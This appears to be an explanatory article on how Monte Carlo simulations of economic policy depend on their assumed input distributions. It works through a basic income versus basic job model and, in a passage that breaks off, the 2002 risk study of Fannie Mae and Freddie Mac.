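# Why Monte Carlo simulations of economic policy are only as good as their assumed input distributions

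## How a policy simulation turns assumptions into probabilities

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how uncertain a calculated result is when its inputs are uncertain. A computer runs the same model many times. On each run, it draws the uncertain inputs at random from probability distributions that an analyst chose beforehand, and records the result. The collected results show how often the model produced high, low or intermediate values.

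Economists and government agencies use Monte Carlo simulation for questions that a single best guess answers poorly, such as how likely a country's debt is to keep rising, or how much a new benefit could cost if more people claim it than expected. The result is calculated from the analyst's assumptions, but it usually comes as a probability or a range, which makes it easy to mistake for a measurement. *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998), a legal scholar's study of the method, warned that the volume of numbers going in and coming out can hide those assumptions from the reader.

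### The procedure

Suppose a government plans a wage subsidy and wants to know its yearly cost. The analyst first writes a one-line model in which the cost equals the number of workers who claim the subsidy times the average payment.

Before running the simulation, the analyst then gives each uncertain quantity an input distribution, which assigns probabilities to its possible values. For example, the number of claimants might follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 2 million, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 300,000. The average payment might follow another normal curve, centred on $1,500 with a standard deviation of $200.

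The computer's first draw might be 1.8 million claimants and a payment of $1,620, which gives a cost of $2.92 billion. The second might be 2.3 million claimants and $1,410, which gives $3.24 billion. The costs from many thousands of draws form the output distribution, which has an average of about $3.0 billion and a standard deviation of about $605 million. Roughly 6 per cent of the runs cost more than $4 billion, which a finance ministry would probably quote as "a 6 per cent risk of exceeding the budget".

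The model's equations, omissions and fixed values are structural assumptions. They stay the same in every run, so the output distribution doesn't reflect any uncertainty about them. For example, the model leaves out any tax that the subsidised workers pay, and it leaves out employers who sack unsubsidised staff to hire subsidised ones. In *Sensitivity Analysis and Model Evaluation in Simulated Dynamic General Equilibrium Economies* (1995), the economist Fabio Canova describes a modeller who sets a parameter at one number as having also chosen a distribution for it, with all the probability on that number.

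### Sampling error and input error

Because the computer makes a finite number of draws, the average it reports differs a little from the average it would reach if it ran forever. The difference is sampling error. Its typical size is

standard error = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the output and n is the number of draws. For the wage subsidy, 100 draws leave a standard error of about $60 million. With 10,000 draws it falls to $6 million, and with a million draws to $0.6 million. A hundred times as many draws buys ten times the precision.

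Analysts can check sampling error by repeating a simulation with separate sequences of random numbers and seeing whether the mean and the tails change. The tails usually take the longest to stabilize. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate people's exposure to pollutants, and its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises assessors to make this check and to run more simulations than they think necessary. The formula for sampling error fails for some outputs with a fat tail, where the probability of extreme values falls so slowly that they can dominate the average. This problem matters a great deal in estimates of catastrophic climate damage.

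Input error comes from a wrong input distribution, and running more draws does not reduce it. Suppose the analyst centred the number of claimants on 2 million when it should have been 2.5 million. The correct average cost is then $3.75 billion. A simulation with a million draws still gives an average of $3.0 billion with a standard error of $0.6 million, so it is wrong by $750 million, more than a thousand times that standard error. The quoted risk is proportionally further off, because with the right centre about 34 per cent of runs exceed $4 billion, compared with the 6 per cent the ministry announced.

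An analyst who reports the first result as "$3.000 billion, plus or minus $1 million" is guilty of false precision, because the bounds are narrower than the analyst's knowledge justifies. They accurately describe the arithmetic but give almost no information about the cost of the subsidy.

### Where the input distributions come from

Analysts base input distributions on historical data, published estimates, or expert judgment, or use a default shape when they have little else. Many simulations mix these sources, and a reader who sees only the output can't tell which source each input came from.

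An analyst with historical data can fit a standard curve to it or have the computer draw directly from the recorded values, which is called resampling. A 2002 study of the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac resampled the history of interest rates. EPA found no consensus among researchers on which approach is better. Fitting a curve smooths the data and may erase real features. Plain resampling can't produce a value outside the record, which is a problem when the question is about rare disasters. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 74 per cent chance that a 30-year record won't include it. A simulation that draws single years from a record without the event gives it a probability of zero.

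The shape of a fitted curve beyond the observed data depends on which type of curve the analyst chose. The data constrain the curve least in the tails, where there are few observations. Goodness-of-fit tests are weak, and can reject a bad curve more reliably than they can identify a good one. EPA calls it statistically incorrect to run these tests on many curves and then present the best-fitting one as though it had been the only candidate.

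The historical data may also not represent the conditions being simulated. EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments* describes two groups of difficulties that arose when EPA tried out a framework for choosing distributions. One was deciding whether to fit a distribution to the data or resample the data, and the other was the representativeness of the data. In economic policy, representativeness seems the harder problem, since a new policy may change the behaviour that the old data recorded.

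Economists have often published many differing estimates of the quantity a model needs. Canova proposed drawing a histogram of these estimates and smoothing it into an input distribution. For risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike uncertain consumption, fifteen years of estimates from comparable models would give a bell shape centred near 2, cut off at zero, with a little probability above 4.

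A histogram of estimates uses more evidence than a single study. It also replaces a practice Canova had good reason to dislike, in which modellers chose one value from a contradictory literature and reported no test of the alternatives. But several studies may use the same data set, so ten estimates may contain much less information than ten independent studies would. Some studies also define the variables differently or assume a model that contradicts the one in the simulation. Canova's remedy is to give unreliable or ill-matched studies less weight, which brings back the analyst's judgment. If every study shares the same flaw, the histogram will be narrow but centred on a wrong value.

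Where there are no usable data, analysts ask experts, and the more careful analysts follow a set procedure, called structured expert elicitation. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) describes one version, the classical model. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every unknown quantity, and so claims a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between the first and last. The experts also answer calibration questions from their own field, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn.

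The calibration questions make the claim testable. An expert who answers ten of them should expect about one true value to fall outside the stated ranges. An accurate expert would have three or more fall outside 7 per cent of the time by chance, and five or more only 0.2 per cent of the time. The classical model uses a probability of this kind to score each expert's statistical accuracy, then combines it with a score for how narrow the ranges are. It weights the experts by the combined score, in which narrow ranges can't make up for often missing the true value.

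One application valued the damage that invasive species brought in by ocean-going ships do to fishing and water supply in the US Great Lakes. All nine experts had strong credentials, but their accuracy scores on thirteen calibration questions ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equal-weight combination of their judgments scored 0.044, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. A performance-weighted combination scored 0.928 and relied on only two experts. The two combinations gave similar median damages, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34 per cent wider.

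The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. In an example from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and lies in a region both thought unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both views and spreads the result from 0 to 11. Cooke and colleagues call averaging percentiles a common and rather severe mistake. Averaging experts' single best guesses is not a safe alternative, because Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors of such forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, and averages of fat-tailed numbers like these may not converge.

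Colson and Cooke note that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. This could well be true of how many people would quit work or start a firm under an economic policy that no country has tried.

When an analyst knows only a plausible lowest and highest value, the usual choices are the uniform distribution, which gives every value in the range the same probability density, and the triangular distribution, which adds a most likely value and slopes down to the two ends. EPA accepts these for a first screening to see which inputs matter, but notes that using them without data is controversial. It also observes that the range of the inputs generally affects the range of the output more than their shape does. For example, for a single input, a symmetric triangular distribution has half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a uniform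 one on the same range, while doubling the range of either quadruples its variance. The two endpoints therefore deserve most of the scrutiny, but they are often the least justified numbers.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. In the 33 classical-model studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, 87 of 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom would fail at the same threshold. To check whether the failures were just noise, they shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy landed in the top 5 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if no expert were better than another. Some experts are therefore better at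 setting ranges than their colleagues, but credentials don't identify them.

Most of those panels dealt with matters such as volcanoes and food poisoning. The evidence on economic forecasters is more directly relevant, and it points broadly the same way. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported on an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts from 1968 onwards. The forecasters had 53 per cent confidence in their accuracy and were right 23 per cent of the time. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied more than 13,300 distributions for stock market returns, gathered from company executives over ten years. The executives' 80 per cent ranges contained the actual return only 36 per cent of the time.

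*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), published on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compared US professional forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors from 1982 to 2022. It found that for forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times the variance the forecasters had stated. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the forecasters were, on average, slightly too cautious. The long-horizon evidence is stronger for output growth than for inflation, where the margin of error always included perfect calibration. Policy simulations mostly look more than a year ahead, where the forecasters' stated uncertainty was least accurate.

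Part of the explanation is how people build a distribution. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked people about everyday quantities such as commuting times, for which the true distribution is on record. The participants' distributions were about as spread out as the real ones. They should have been wider, because someone who is unsure where the real distribution lies should allow for that uncertainty too. The participants knew their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to express that in numbers. Soll and colleagues point to a better format, in which people assign probabilities to a fixed set of ranges. It helps, but the US forecasters already use it.

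If the true errors follow a normal curve centred on the stated value, an 80 per cent range that contains the truth 36 per cent of the time implies a standard deviation about 2.7 times too small. The factor is 2.4 for a 90 per cent range that contains the truth half the time, which Soll and colleagues give as the bad end of the earlier findings. An analyst who enters the experts' numbers unadjusted carries the error into the output, and running the model will not reveal it.

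### Why a uniform distribution is not neutral

A distribution that is uniform on a quantity is not uniform on its reciprocal or its logarithm. Analysts often defend a uniform distribution as the honest way to express ignorance because it favours no value over another, but this is true only for the form in which they wrote the quantity.

Suppose a job-creation scheme will cost between $10,000 and $100,000 per job, so $1 million will create between 10 and 100 jobs. An analyst who knows nothing more could assign a uniform distribution to the cost per job, to the number of jobs per $1 million, or to the logarithm of either (the two logarithms give the same result). The government will go ahead if $1 million creates more than 50 jobs, which means a cost below $20,000 per job.

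| Quantity treated as uniform | Median jobs per $1 million | Average jobs per $1 million | Chance of more than 50 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per job | 18 | 26 | 11% |
| Logarithm of either quantity | 32 | 39 | 30% |
| Jobs per $1 million | 55 | 55 | 56% |

The same knowledge can give a chance of success of 11, 30 or 56 per cent. The 11 per cent figure arises because costs below $20,000 fill one-ninth of the cost range, and the 56 per cent figure because results above 50 jobs fill five-ninths of the jobs range. Describing the scheme by its cost per job or by its jobs per million dollars is a choice of wording, yet it determines whether the scheme looks unlikely to succeed or slightly more likely than not.

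The effect shrinks as the range narrows. If the cost had been between $18,000 and $22,000, the three choices would have given chances of 50, 53 and 55 per cent. The choice of scale matters mainly for wide ranges, which analysts use when they know least.

### Inputs that move together

Even if every distribution is right, the analyst still has to decide how the inputs vary together. Poulter notes that the simplest Monte Carlo simulations usually draw them independently, so a high draw for one input doesn't make a high draw for another any more or less likely.

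Suppose a result is the product of four lognormal inputs, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a normal curve, and the analyst is 90 per cent sure that each input is within a factor of 3 of its central value. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each input's 90 per cent range a half-width of log 3. If the inputs are independent, their variances add, so the half-width for the product is √4 × log 3, or 2 log 3, and the analyst can be 90 per cent sure of the product to within a factor of 3² = 9. If the inputs move together perfectly, the half-widths themselves add, to 4 log 3, and the factor is 3⁴ = 81. With a central value of $100 million, the 90 per cent range runs from about $11 million to $900 million if the inputs are independent, and from about $1.2 million to $8.1 billion if they move together perfectly.

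If every pair of logarithms has a correlation of 0.5, the factor falls in between, at about 32. It would be below 9 if the inputs tended to offset each other.

The same calculation shows what simulation can add to a simpler method. A cautious official without a computer might multiply the 95th percentiles of the inputs and get 81 times the central value. If the inputs are independent, the chance of a result that high is about one in 2,000, much smaller than the one in 20 the official had in mind for each input. Poulter reports that the state of New Jersey used upper-end values for three exposure factors to estimate the risk from chloroform in soil, and that the estimate was almost nine times higher than the 95th percentile of a simulation.

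That correction is only as reliable as the assumption that the inputs are independent. Economic inputs often have a common cause. In a recession, for example, unemployment rises, tax revenue falls and more people claim benefits. A budget simulation that draws these three inputs separately will rarely put the bad values in the same run, so it will make a large deficit look less likely than it is. EPA says that correlation matters most when the question is about the upper end of the output. When an analyst suspects a link but lacks the data to measure it, EPA advises running the model under several assumed degrees of dependence and reporting all the results.

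### Variance share

An analyst who has a result will want to know which input is responsible for most of its spread. When the output is a sum of independent inputs, the answer is exact. The variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances, so each input's variance share is

share of input i = variance of input i / variance of the output,

and the shares add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a reform's net cost is the sum of three independent items with standard deviations of $3 billion, $4 billion and $12 billion. The variances are 9, 16 and 144, which add up to 169, so the total has a standard deviation of $13 billion. The three items account for about 5, 9 and 85 per cent of the variance. Knowing the first item exactly would reduce the total's standard deviation to about $12.6 billion. Halving the third item's standard deviation would reduce the total's to $7.8 billion, so research money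 should go to the third item.

The same rule applies to the logarithms of independent inputs that are multiplied together, and each of the four equal inputs in the example has a 25 per cent share. When inputs are correlated, part of the variance belongs to pairs of inputs and cannot simply be divided among individual ones. Models that neither add nor multiply their inputs need more formal methods of sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs and assumptions that most affect a result.

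Each input's share of the variance depends on how wide the analyst made the input distributions. If the expert behind the first item was as overconfident as the executives whom Ben-David and colleagues surveyed, the item's standard deviation is about $8 billion, not $3 billion, and its share is 29 per cent instead of 5. The item looked least worth studying only because its expert was the most confident. An input that the analyst fixed at a single value has a share of zero, however little anyone knows about it.

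## Basic income against a guaranteed job, 2013: a simulation that can be checked by hand

In November 2013 the mathematician Chris Stucchio published *Modelling a Basic Income with Python and Monte Carlo Simulation*, a blog post comparing two ways for the US government to support people without work. A basic income pays every adult citizen the same sum, with no conditions. A basic job pays that sum only to people who do low-skilled work for the government or are disabled. Stucchio had little data on either scheme and guessed most of the input distributions. The post includes the code, so a reader can trace each part of the answer to the guess behind it.

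### The model

Both schemes pay $14,500 a year, the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour for 40 hours a week over 50 weeks. The model fixes the number of adults at 227 million, the labour force at 154 million and the number of disabled adults at 21 million. It treats the remaining 52 million adults as non-workers, and roughly that many people take the government's jobs under the basic-job scheme. The other inputs are random.

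| Scheme | Uncertain input | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Administration, per adult | Normal, mean $250, standard deviation $75 |
| Basic income | Change in the number of non-workers | Uniform, −5% to +10% |
| Basic income | Hourly output of those who stop or start work | Normal, mean $10, standard deviation $1 |
| Basic income | Great works by non-workers, worth $1 billion each | One chance in 10 million per person |
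| Basic job | Administration, per disabled person | Normal, mean $500, standard deviation $150 |
| Basic job | Supervision and supplies, per worker | Normal, mean $5,000, standard deviation $1,500 |
| Basic job | Change in the number of basic workers | Uniform, −20% to +5% |
| Basic job | Hourly output of a basic worker | Uniform, $0 to $7.25 |

Stucchio called the great works the "JK Rowling effect", after the novelist who wrote the first Harry Potter book while living on British welfare payments. He gave reasons for some of the other distributions. He capped a basic worker's output at $7.25 an hour because anyone who could produce more would presumably find a private job at the minimum wage. A basic income could push employment either way, since it lets people live without a job but also ends the benefit cuts that penalize welfare recipients for earning. Stucchio thought it more likely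 to reduce work, so he extended the range further in that direction. For the cost of administration, he said only that anything from nothing to $500 per person seemed reasonable.

The two output distributions did not overlap. In 32,768 runs, the cheapest basic income cost $3.23 trillion a year and the most expensive basic job cost $1.55 trillion. Stucchio put the likely cost at $3.25 to $3.5 trillion for the basic income and about $1 trillion for the basic job. He concluded that, on these assumptions, the basic job was "a vastly better policy proposal".

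### Redoing it with mean values

Nearly all of the basic income's cost comes from one multiplication:

227 million adults × $14,500 = $3.29 trillion.

With each random input at its mean, administration adds $57 billion. Lost work adds $27 billion, because a 2.5 per cent rise in non-workers means 1.3 million people each stop producing about $20,800 a year. Great works subtract $5 billion, bringing the total to $3.37 trillion.

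The standard deviations of these three items are about $17 billion, $47 billion and $2 billion. The model draws them independently, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is √(17² + 47² + 2²), or about $50 billion. This is all the randomness in the basic-income model, and it equals 1.5 per cent of the cost.

For the basic job, the mean number of workers is 7.5 per cent below 52 million, or 48.1 million. Each costs $14,500 in pay and $5,000 in supervision and produces $7,250 of output, for a net cost of $12,250. The net cost for all workers is therefore $589 billion. Payments to disabled people and the cost of administering those payments add $315 billion, for a total of $904 billion.

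This total is much less certain, with a standard deviation of about $220 billion, and most of the uncertainty comes from the value of an hour's work. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, so a range of $0 to $7.25 gives $2.09. Over 2,000 hours a year and 48.1 million workers, that comes to $201 billion. The value of an hour's work therefore accounts for about 84 per cent of the total's variance, supervision for 11 per cent and the number of workers for 4 per cent.

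The histogram for the basic job is wide mainly because Stucchio gave hourly output a uniform distribution. A symmetric triangular distribution on the same range would have reduced the standard deviation of the total to about $167 billion, and the post gives no evidence for preferring either shape.

None of this affects the ranking. The schemes' means differ by $2.47 trillion, about eleven times the standard deviation of the difference, so a single run would almost certainly have put the schemes in the same order as all 32,768 runs did. The gap would close only if supervising a basic worker cost about $56,000 a year instead of $5,000, or if the average worker destroyed $22 of value an hour.

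### Two terms with the wrong sign

The function Stucchio printed for the basic income returns costs minus benefits, so a loss should raise the result and a gain should lower it. Two of its four terms have the wrong sign. The code subtracts the output lost when people stop working, and it adds $1 billion for every great work, such as J.K. Rowling's, so more great works would make the basic income appear more expensive.

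Correcting both signs raises the mean by 1.3 per cent, from $3.33 trillion to $3.37 trillion. The published results may never have contained the error. The printed function can't run, because it calls the great-works function without a required argument, the number of non-workers, so Stucchio must have run a different version. The reported minimum of $3.23 trillion is also about what the corrected signs would give, while the printed signs would probably have given a minimum closer to $3.19 trillion.

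A reader could not have spotted the mistake from the histogram, where the fixed payment of $3.29 trillion swamps both terms.

### What the ranking rests on

One critic of the post reduced its simulation to two lines of arithmetic. The critic calculated the cost of the basic income as the population times the payment, and the cost of the basic job as the payments to disabled people and non-workers minus the median value of the work. The other variables contributed very little, and the ranking followed from the trivial fact that paying everyone costs more than paying some people and getting useful work from most of them.

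The shortcut is rougher for the basic job than for the basic income, because it leaves out supervision, which adds about $240 billion, and comes to only $680 billion. But the critic was right about the ranking, and credited the simulation with showing that the extra variables could not plausibly change the ranking.

The more serious objection was that Stucchio's model leaves out what the income is worth to those who receive it, and what free time is worth to them. The model counts what each scheme costs the government and what people produce. The critic did not claim that including these benefits would reverse the result, since some people might be better off with a job, for example because they take pride in it. Stucchio had challenged anyone who disagreed to write code, but changing the model's existing inputs could not reveal this omission, which a critic could point out in a sentence.

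A commenter on the critique pointed out that the model counts the $14,500 as a cost when the government pays it but never as a benefit when somebody receives it. A payment from one citizen to another moves resources without using them up. It makes the country poorer only through side effects, for example if recipients work less because they have more money, or taxpayers work less because they keep less of their earnings.

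The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) applies the same rule to federal programmes. Its *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) tells analysts to exclude pure transfers from net benefits, because the recipients' gain matches the payers' loss, and to discuss separately who gains and who loses. It also tells them to count benefits and costs to society rather than to the federal government. OMB replaced this guidance in 2023, but its director restored it in April 2025 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

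A finance ministry would still want to know the budget cost. Stucchio's total isn't quite the budget cost either, because it includes the private output lost when people stop working and the value of novels, neither of which is government spending. A lower budget cost would also not be enough to make a basic job the better policy.

### The comparison without transfers

The figures below were recalculated from the post's mean values, with the signs corrected. Neither Stucchio nor the critics published them. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

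| Item | Basic income | Basic job |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to recipients | 3,292 | 1,002 |
| Administration and supervision | 57 | 251 |
| Output lost when people stop work | 27 | not modelled |
| Great works | −5 | not modelled |
| Output of basic workers | not applicable | −349 |
| **Total as the post counts it** | **3,370** | **904** |
| **Total without the payments** | **79** | **−98** |

Without the payments, the basic job produces a small net gain and the basic income a small net loss. The basic job still leads, but by $176 billion instead of $2.47 trillion, so the payments made up 93 per cent of the original gap.

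The input distributions now matter. The standard deviation of the difference is about $220 billion, which is larger than the lead, so the basic income would win in roughly a quarter of runs. The lead would disappear if basic workers produced an average of $1.79 an hour instead of $3.63. Even the two sign errors, which were trivial before, would have reduced the lead by a quarter.

The model also assigns no value to the free time workers give up. At 2,000 hours each, 48.1 million people work about 96 billion hours a year. Dividing $176 billion by 96 billion hours gives $1.83 an hour. If the average basic worker values an hour of free time at more than that, the basic income comes out ahead.

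Their time is probably worth more. Mas and Pallais (2019), in *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-work Time*, offered job applicants randomly varied combinations of wages and hours and inferred the value of their time from their choices. For unemployed applicants, the leisure and household work lost to a full-time job were worth 60 per cent of what the worker could produce after tax. Ignoring tax, 60 per cent of $7.25 is $4.35 an hour. Even 60 per cent of $3.63, the average hourly output of a basic worker in the model, is $2.18. At $4.35 an hour, the basic workers' time is worth $418 billion a year, and the basic income leads by $242 billion.

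Unlike those applicants, most of the 52 million people in the model are not looking for work. The official US labour force includes unemployed people who are seeking a job, so the 52 million are mainly retired people, students and people looking after their families. Many of them could have taken a minimum-wage job and chose not to, which suggests that their time is worth more to them than $4.35. That choice also makes it doubtful that 48 million would sign up for a basic job, but the number in the model never falls below 41.6 million.

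A job can also be worth more to people than the pay. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated a voluntary job guarantee that began in Austria in 2020 and found that it improved participants' economic and non-economic well-being, though not their physical health. For people like these, the hours at work may be a benefit instead of a burden. The study did not test a basic income, so it doesn't show which scheme they would have preferred, but its findings mean the missing value could favour either one.

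### The cost of raising the money

A transfer does not itself use up resources, but the taxes that pay for it discourage people from working and investing. Economists call the resulting loss the excess burden of taxation. OMB adopted 25 cents per dollar of revenue as a reasonable estimate of it.

Including administration and supervision, the government spends $3.35 trillion on the basic income and $1.25 trillion on the basic job, a difference of about $2.1 trillion. If raising each dollar costs 25 cents, raising the difference costs $524 billion, which is enough to put the basic job ahead again.

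| What the comparison includes | Scheme ahead | Lead ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the post, including payments | Basic job | 2,466 |
| The same, without the payments | Basic job | 176 |
| Also basic workers' time, at $4.35 an hour | Basic income | 242 |
| Also excess burden, at 25 cents per dollar | Basic job | 282 |
| Excess burden at 6 cents per dollar instead | Basic income | 117 |

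The last row uses the low end of the published estimates of the excess burden, which Stucchio's model omits. OMB's *Marginal Excess Tax Burden as a Potential Cost Under E.O. 13771* cites a textbook that reports values from 6 to 43 per cent of revenue, and other research that puts the figure at roughly 40 to 50 per cent. With workers' time at $4.35 an hour, the two schemes tie when the excess burden is about 12 cents per dollar of revenue. Raising it from 6 to 43 cents changes the comparison by about $775 billion, more than three times the standard deviation that all of Stucchio's random inputs produce together.

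The 25-cent figure doesn't fit this case well. OMB wrote its rule for public investments such as roads, and the estimate describes the loss from raising a little more revenue. An extra $2.1 trillion would have been about a seventh of the US economy in 2010, the year of the model's population data. The loss per dollar normally grows as tax rates rise, so 25 cents may be too low for an increase that large.

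It is also unclear how much extra money a basic income would take from anyone. Most people would receive the grant and pay it back in higher taxes. Rossbach and Widerquist (2026), in *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967–2024*, estimated the cost of a plan that pays $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child and adds a 50 per cent tax on a household's other income until the whole grant has been taken back. The gross cost, which is the grant times the number of people, is $4.86 trillion. The net cost, which is the money the plan moves from some people to others plus administration, is $784 billion, about one-sixth as much. Rossbach and Widerquist argue that the gross figure isn't a cost in any meaningful sense.

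If the same fraction applied to Stucchio's scheme, the payments would cost about $530 billion instead of $3.29 trillion. The total would be about $610 billion, less than the $904 billion for the basic job, so the ranking would reverse even without removing the transfers or putting a value on free time. The comparison is rough, because the one-sixth comes from a different plan and from 2024 incomes. The excess burden would also remain, because someone who loses half of every extra dollar to the new tax has less reason to earn it. Rossbach and Widerquist deliberately left effects on incentives out of their estimate.

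### The case for writing the code

Stucchio warns readers not to be blinded by numbers, and says that the most likely reason for a wrong conclusion is a wrong assumption. He argues that modelling is useful because anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject some assumption, and explicit code helps the two sides find out which. Bill Allen, a programmer who rewrote the simulation in another language, neither endorsed nor rejected the conclusion, but admired the attempt to build a logical framework for such a contentious issue (Allen, 2013).

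Stucchio tested the post's assumptions once, supposing that the model had overestimated how far a basic income discourages work and underestimated the cost of running basic jobs. The altered version raises supervision from $5,000 to $7,500 per worker, which adds about $120 billion to the cost of the basic job. The ranking didn't change. However, the new range for non-workers, −10 to +15 per cent, still has a mean of 2.5 per cent. This made the effect on work more uncertain but no smaller on average, so it didn't test whether the model had overestimated that effect. Lowering the average would not have changed the ranking either, since removing the effect entirely saves only $27 billion.

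The better evidence for the defence came the next day. A reader, Jeremy Scheff, had modified the code and reached a very different answer. In a follow-up post, Stucchio copied Scheff's changes into the original model one at a time to see which ones mattered:

- Scheff halved the direct cost of the basic income, on the grounds that the government could phase the payment out as income rises. This had a dramatic effect.
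- Scheff assumed that a basic income would make working adults up to 20 per cent more productive. This also had a large effect. Even at only $10 an hour, a full 20 per cent gain for 154 million people would be worth about $640 billion a year.
- Scheff allowed for basic workers who do more harm than good, which made the basic job up to $500 billion more expensive. Stucchio considered this significant but not decisive.
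- Scheff assumed that 2 million people on disability benefits would start work if they had a basic income. This barely changed the result.

The exercise spared both of them an argument about disability benefits that could not have changed the outcome. It also led them to the question of gross and net cost, which Stucchio called a major point of disagreement and admitted he did not understand. Halving the direct cost would not have reversed the ranking by itself, because the basic income would still have cost about $1.7 trillion, but it would have narrowed the gap more than any plausible change to the original random inputs.

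Scheff's most important change was to a fixed number, and a spreadsheet of mean values would have located the disagreement as well as random draws did. There was very little data on whether a phase-out could halve the cost or whether a basic income would raise productivity, so Stucchio did not try to persuade Scheff on either question, but he hoped that data would eventually settle both.

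## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002: a default risk put below one in 500,000

*Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, March 2002) estimated the risk that the US government would have to pay the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two very large mortgage companies. Fannie Mae commissioned the study. Joseph Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, and Jonathan and Peter Orszag ran an economic consulting firm. Unlike Stucchio, who had mostly guesses, they had four decades of interest-rate data and a shorter record of mortgage losses. They called the risk "effectively zero", but the government took over both companies six and a half years later.

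### The companies and their stress test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. They either keep the mortgages or bundle them into securities for other investors, with a promise to cover the losses if borrowers default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home mortgages.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were private companies with federal charters and special privileges. By law, their securities had to state that the government did not back them, but many investors believed that it would never let the companies default. This belief acted as an implicit guarantee and let the companies borrow more cheaply. In 2001 the Congressional Budget Office valued the companies' special status at $10.6 billion, and some observers took this to mean that the government faced large expected costs from defaults. Stiglitz and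 the Orszags set out to estimate those costs directly.

Their argument relied on a new capital rule. Capital is the cushion that absorbs a company's losses before its creditors lose anything. A 1992 law created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set the companies' capital with a stress test, a calculation of how they would fare in ten years of very bad conditions:

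- The yield on ten-year US Treasury debt falls by half or rises by three-quarters within a year, then stays there for nine more years. The change is generally no more than 6 percentage points. A yield of 6 per cent would go to 3 per cent or 10.5 per cent.
- The yield curve, which is the pattern of yields on shorter and longer debts, takes a specified shape. It slopes upwards if rates have fallen and is flat if they have risen.
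- Mortgage losses are severe across the whole country. OFHEO's benchmark was a group of loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, which lost 9.4 per cent of their value over ten years.

Each company needed enough capital to survive the worse of the two interest-rate scenarios, plus 30 per cent for management and operations risk. Both had enough when the study came out. OFHEO (2002) reported that on 31 March Fannie Mae had $26.3 billion against a requirement of $20.2 billion, and Freddie Mac had $21.4 billion against $5.7 billion. But the requirement was sensitive to the details of the test. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing pointed out that Fannie Mae would have failed the 1999 draft of the test on its 1996 and 1997 figures.

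### Three million simulated decades

Stiglitz and colleagues assumed that the implicit guarantee was as good as an explicit one, that OFHEO enforced the capital rule effectively, and that both companies held enough capital to pass the test. They argued that the chance of insolvency must then be smaller than the chance of a shock at least as severe as the one in the test.

To estimate the chance of such a shock, they fitted a time-series model to monthly yields on seven maturities of Treasury debt from December 1958 to September 2000. In the model, each month's changes in yields depend on those of the previous four months plus random errors. For each simulated month, the computer drew errors from the model's errors on the historical data. A normal curve would have been a poor substitute, because monthly changes in yields have fat tails. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that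 is zero for a normal curve, was 6 for the ten-year yield and 21 for the three-month yield. Since errors accumulate from month to month, a simulated yield could leave its historical range even though no single error could fall outside the range of historical errors.

Data on the companies' credit losses were public only from 1983, and only once a year. Stiglitz and colleagues used a simple equation:

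dₜ = α + βdₜ₋₁ + γrₜ₋₁ + σεₜ,

where d is the logarithm of the yearly loss rate, r is the logarithm of the ten-year yield, and ε is a random shock from a normal curve. They then counted how many of 3 million simulated futures met the conditions of the stress test, adding one condition at a time. They did this once from the economic conditions of 2000 and once across all possible starting points.

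| Conditions met | Rates fall, from 2000 | Rates fall, all starts | Rates rise, from 2000 | Rates rise, all starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the ten-year yield | 65 | 49,777 | 0 | 22,746 |
| The above, and the yield stays there for nine more years | 18 | 29,709 | 0 | 256 |
| The above, and the yield curve has the specified shape | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The above, and credit losses of 0.98% a year for ten years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

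The probability in the first row depends heavily on the starting point. The initial fall in rates had a chance of about one in 46,000 from the conditions of 2000, and one in 60 across all starting points. Stiglitz and colleagues explained that interest rates tend to be more volatile when they are high, and in 2000 they were fairly low. A government that guarantees debt indefinitely will face many starting points, so one in 60 seems the more relevant figure.

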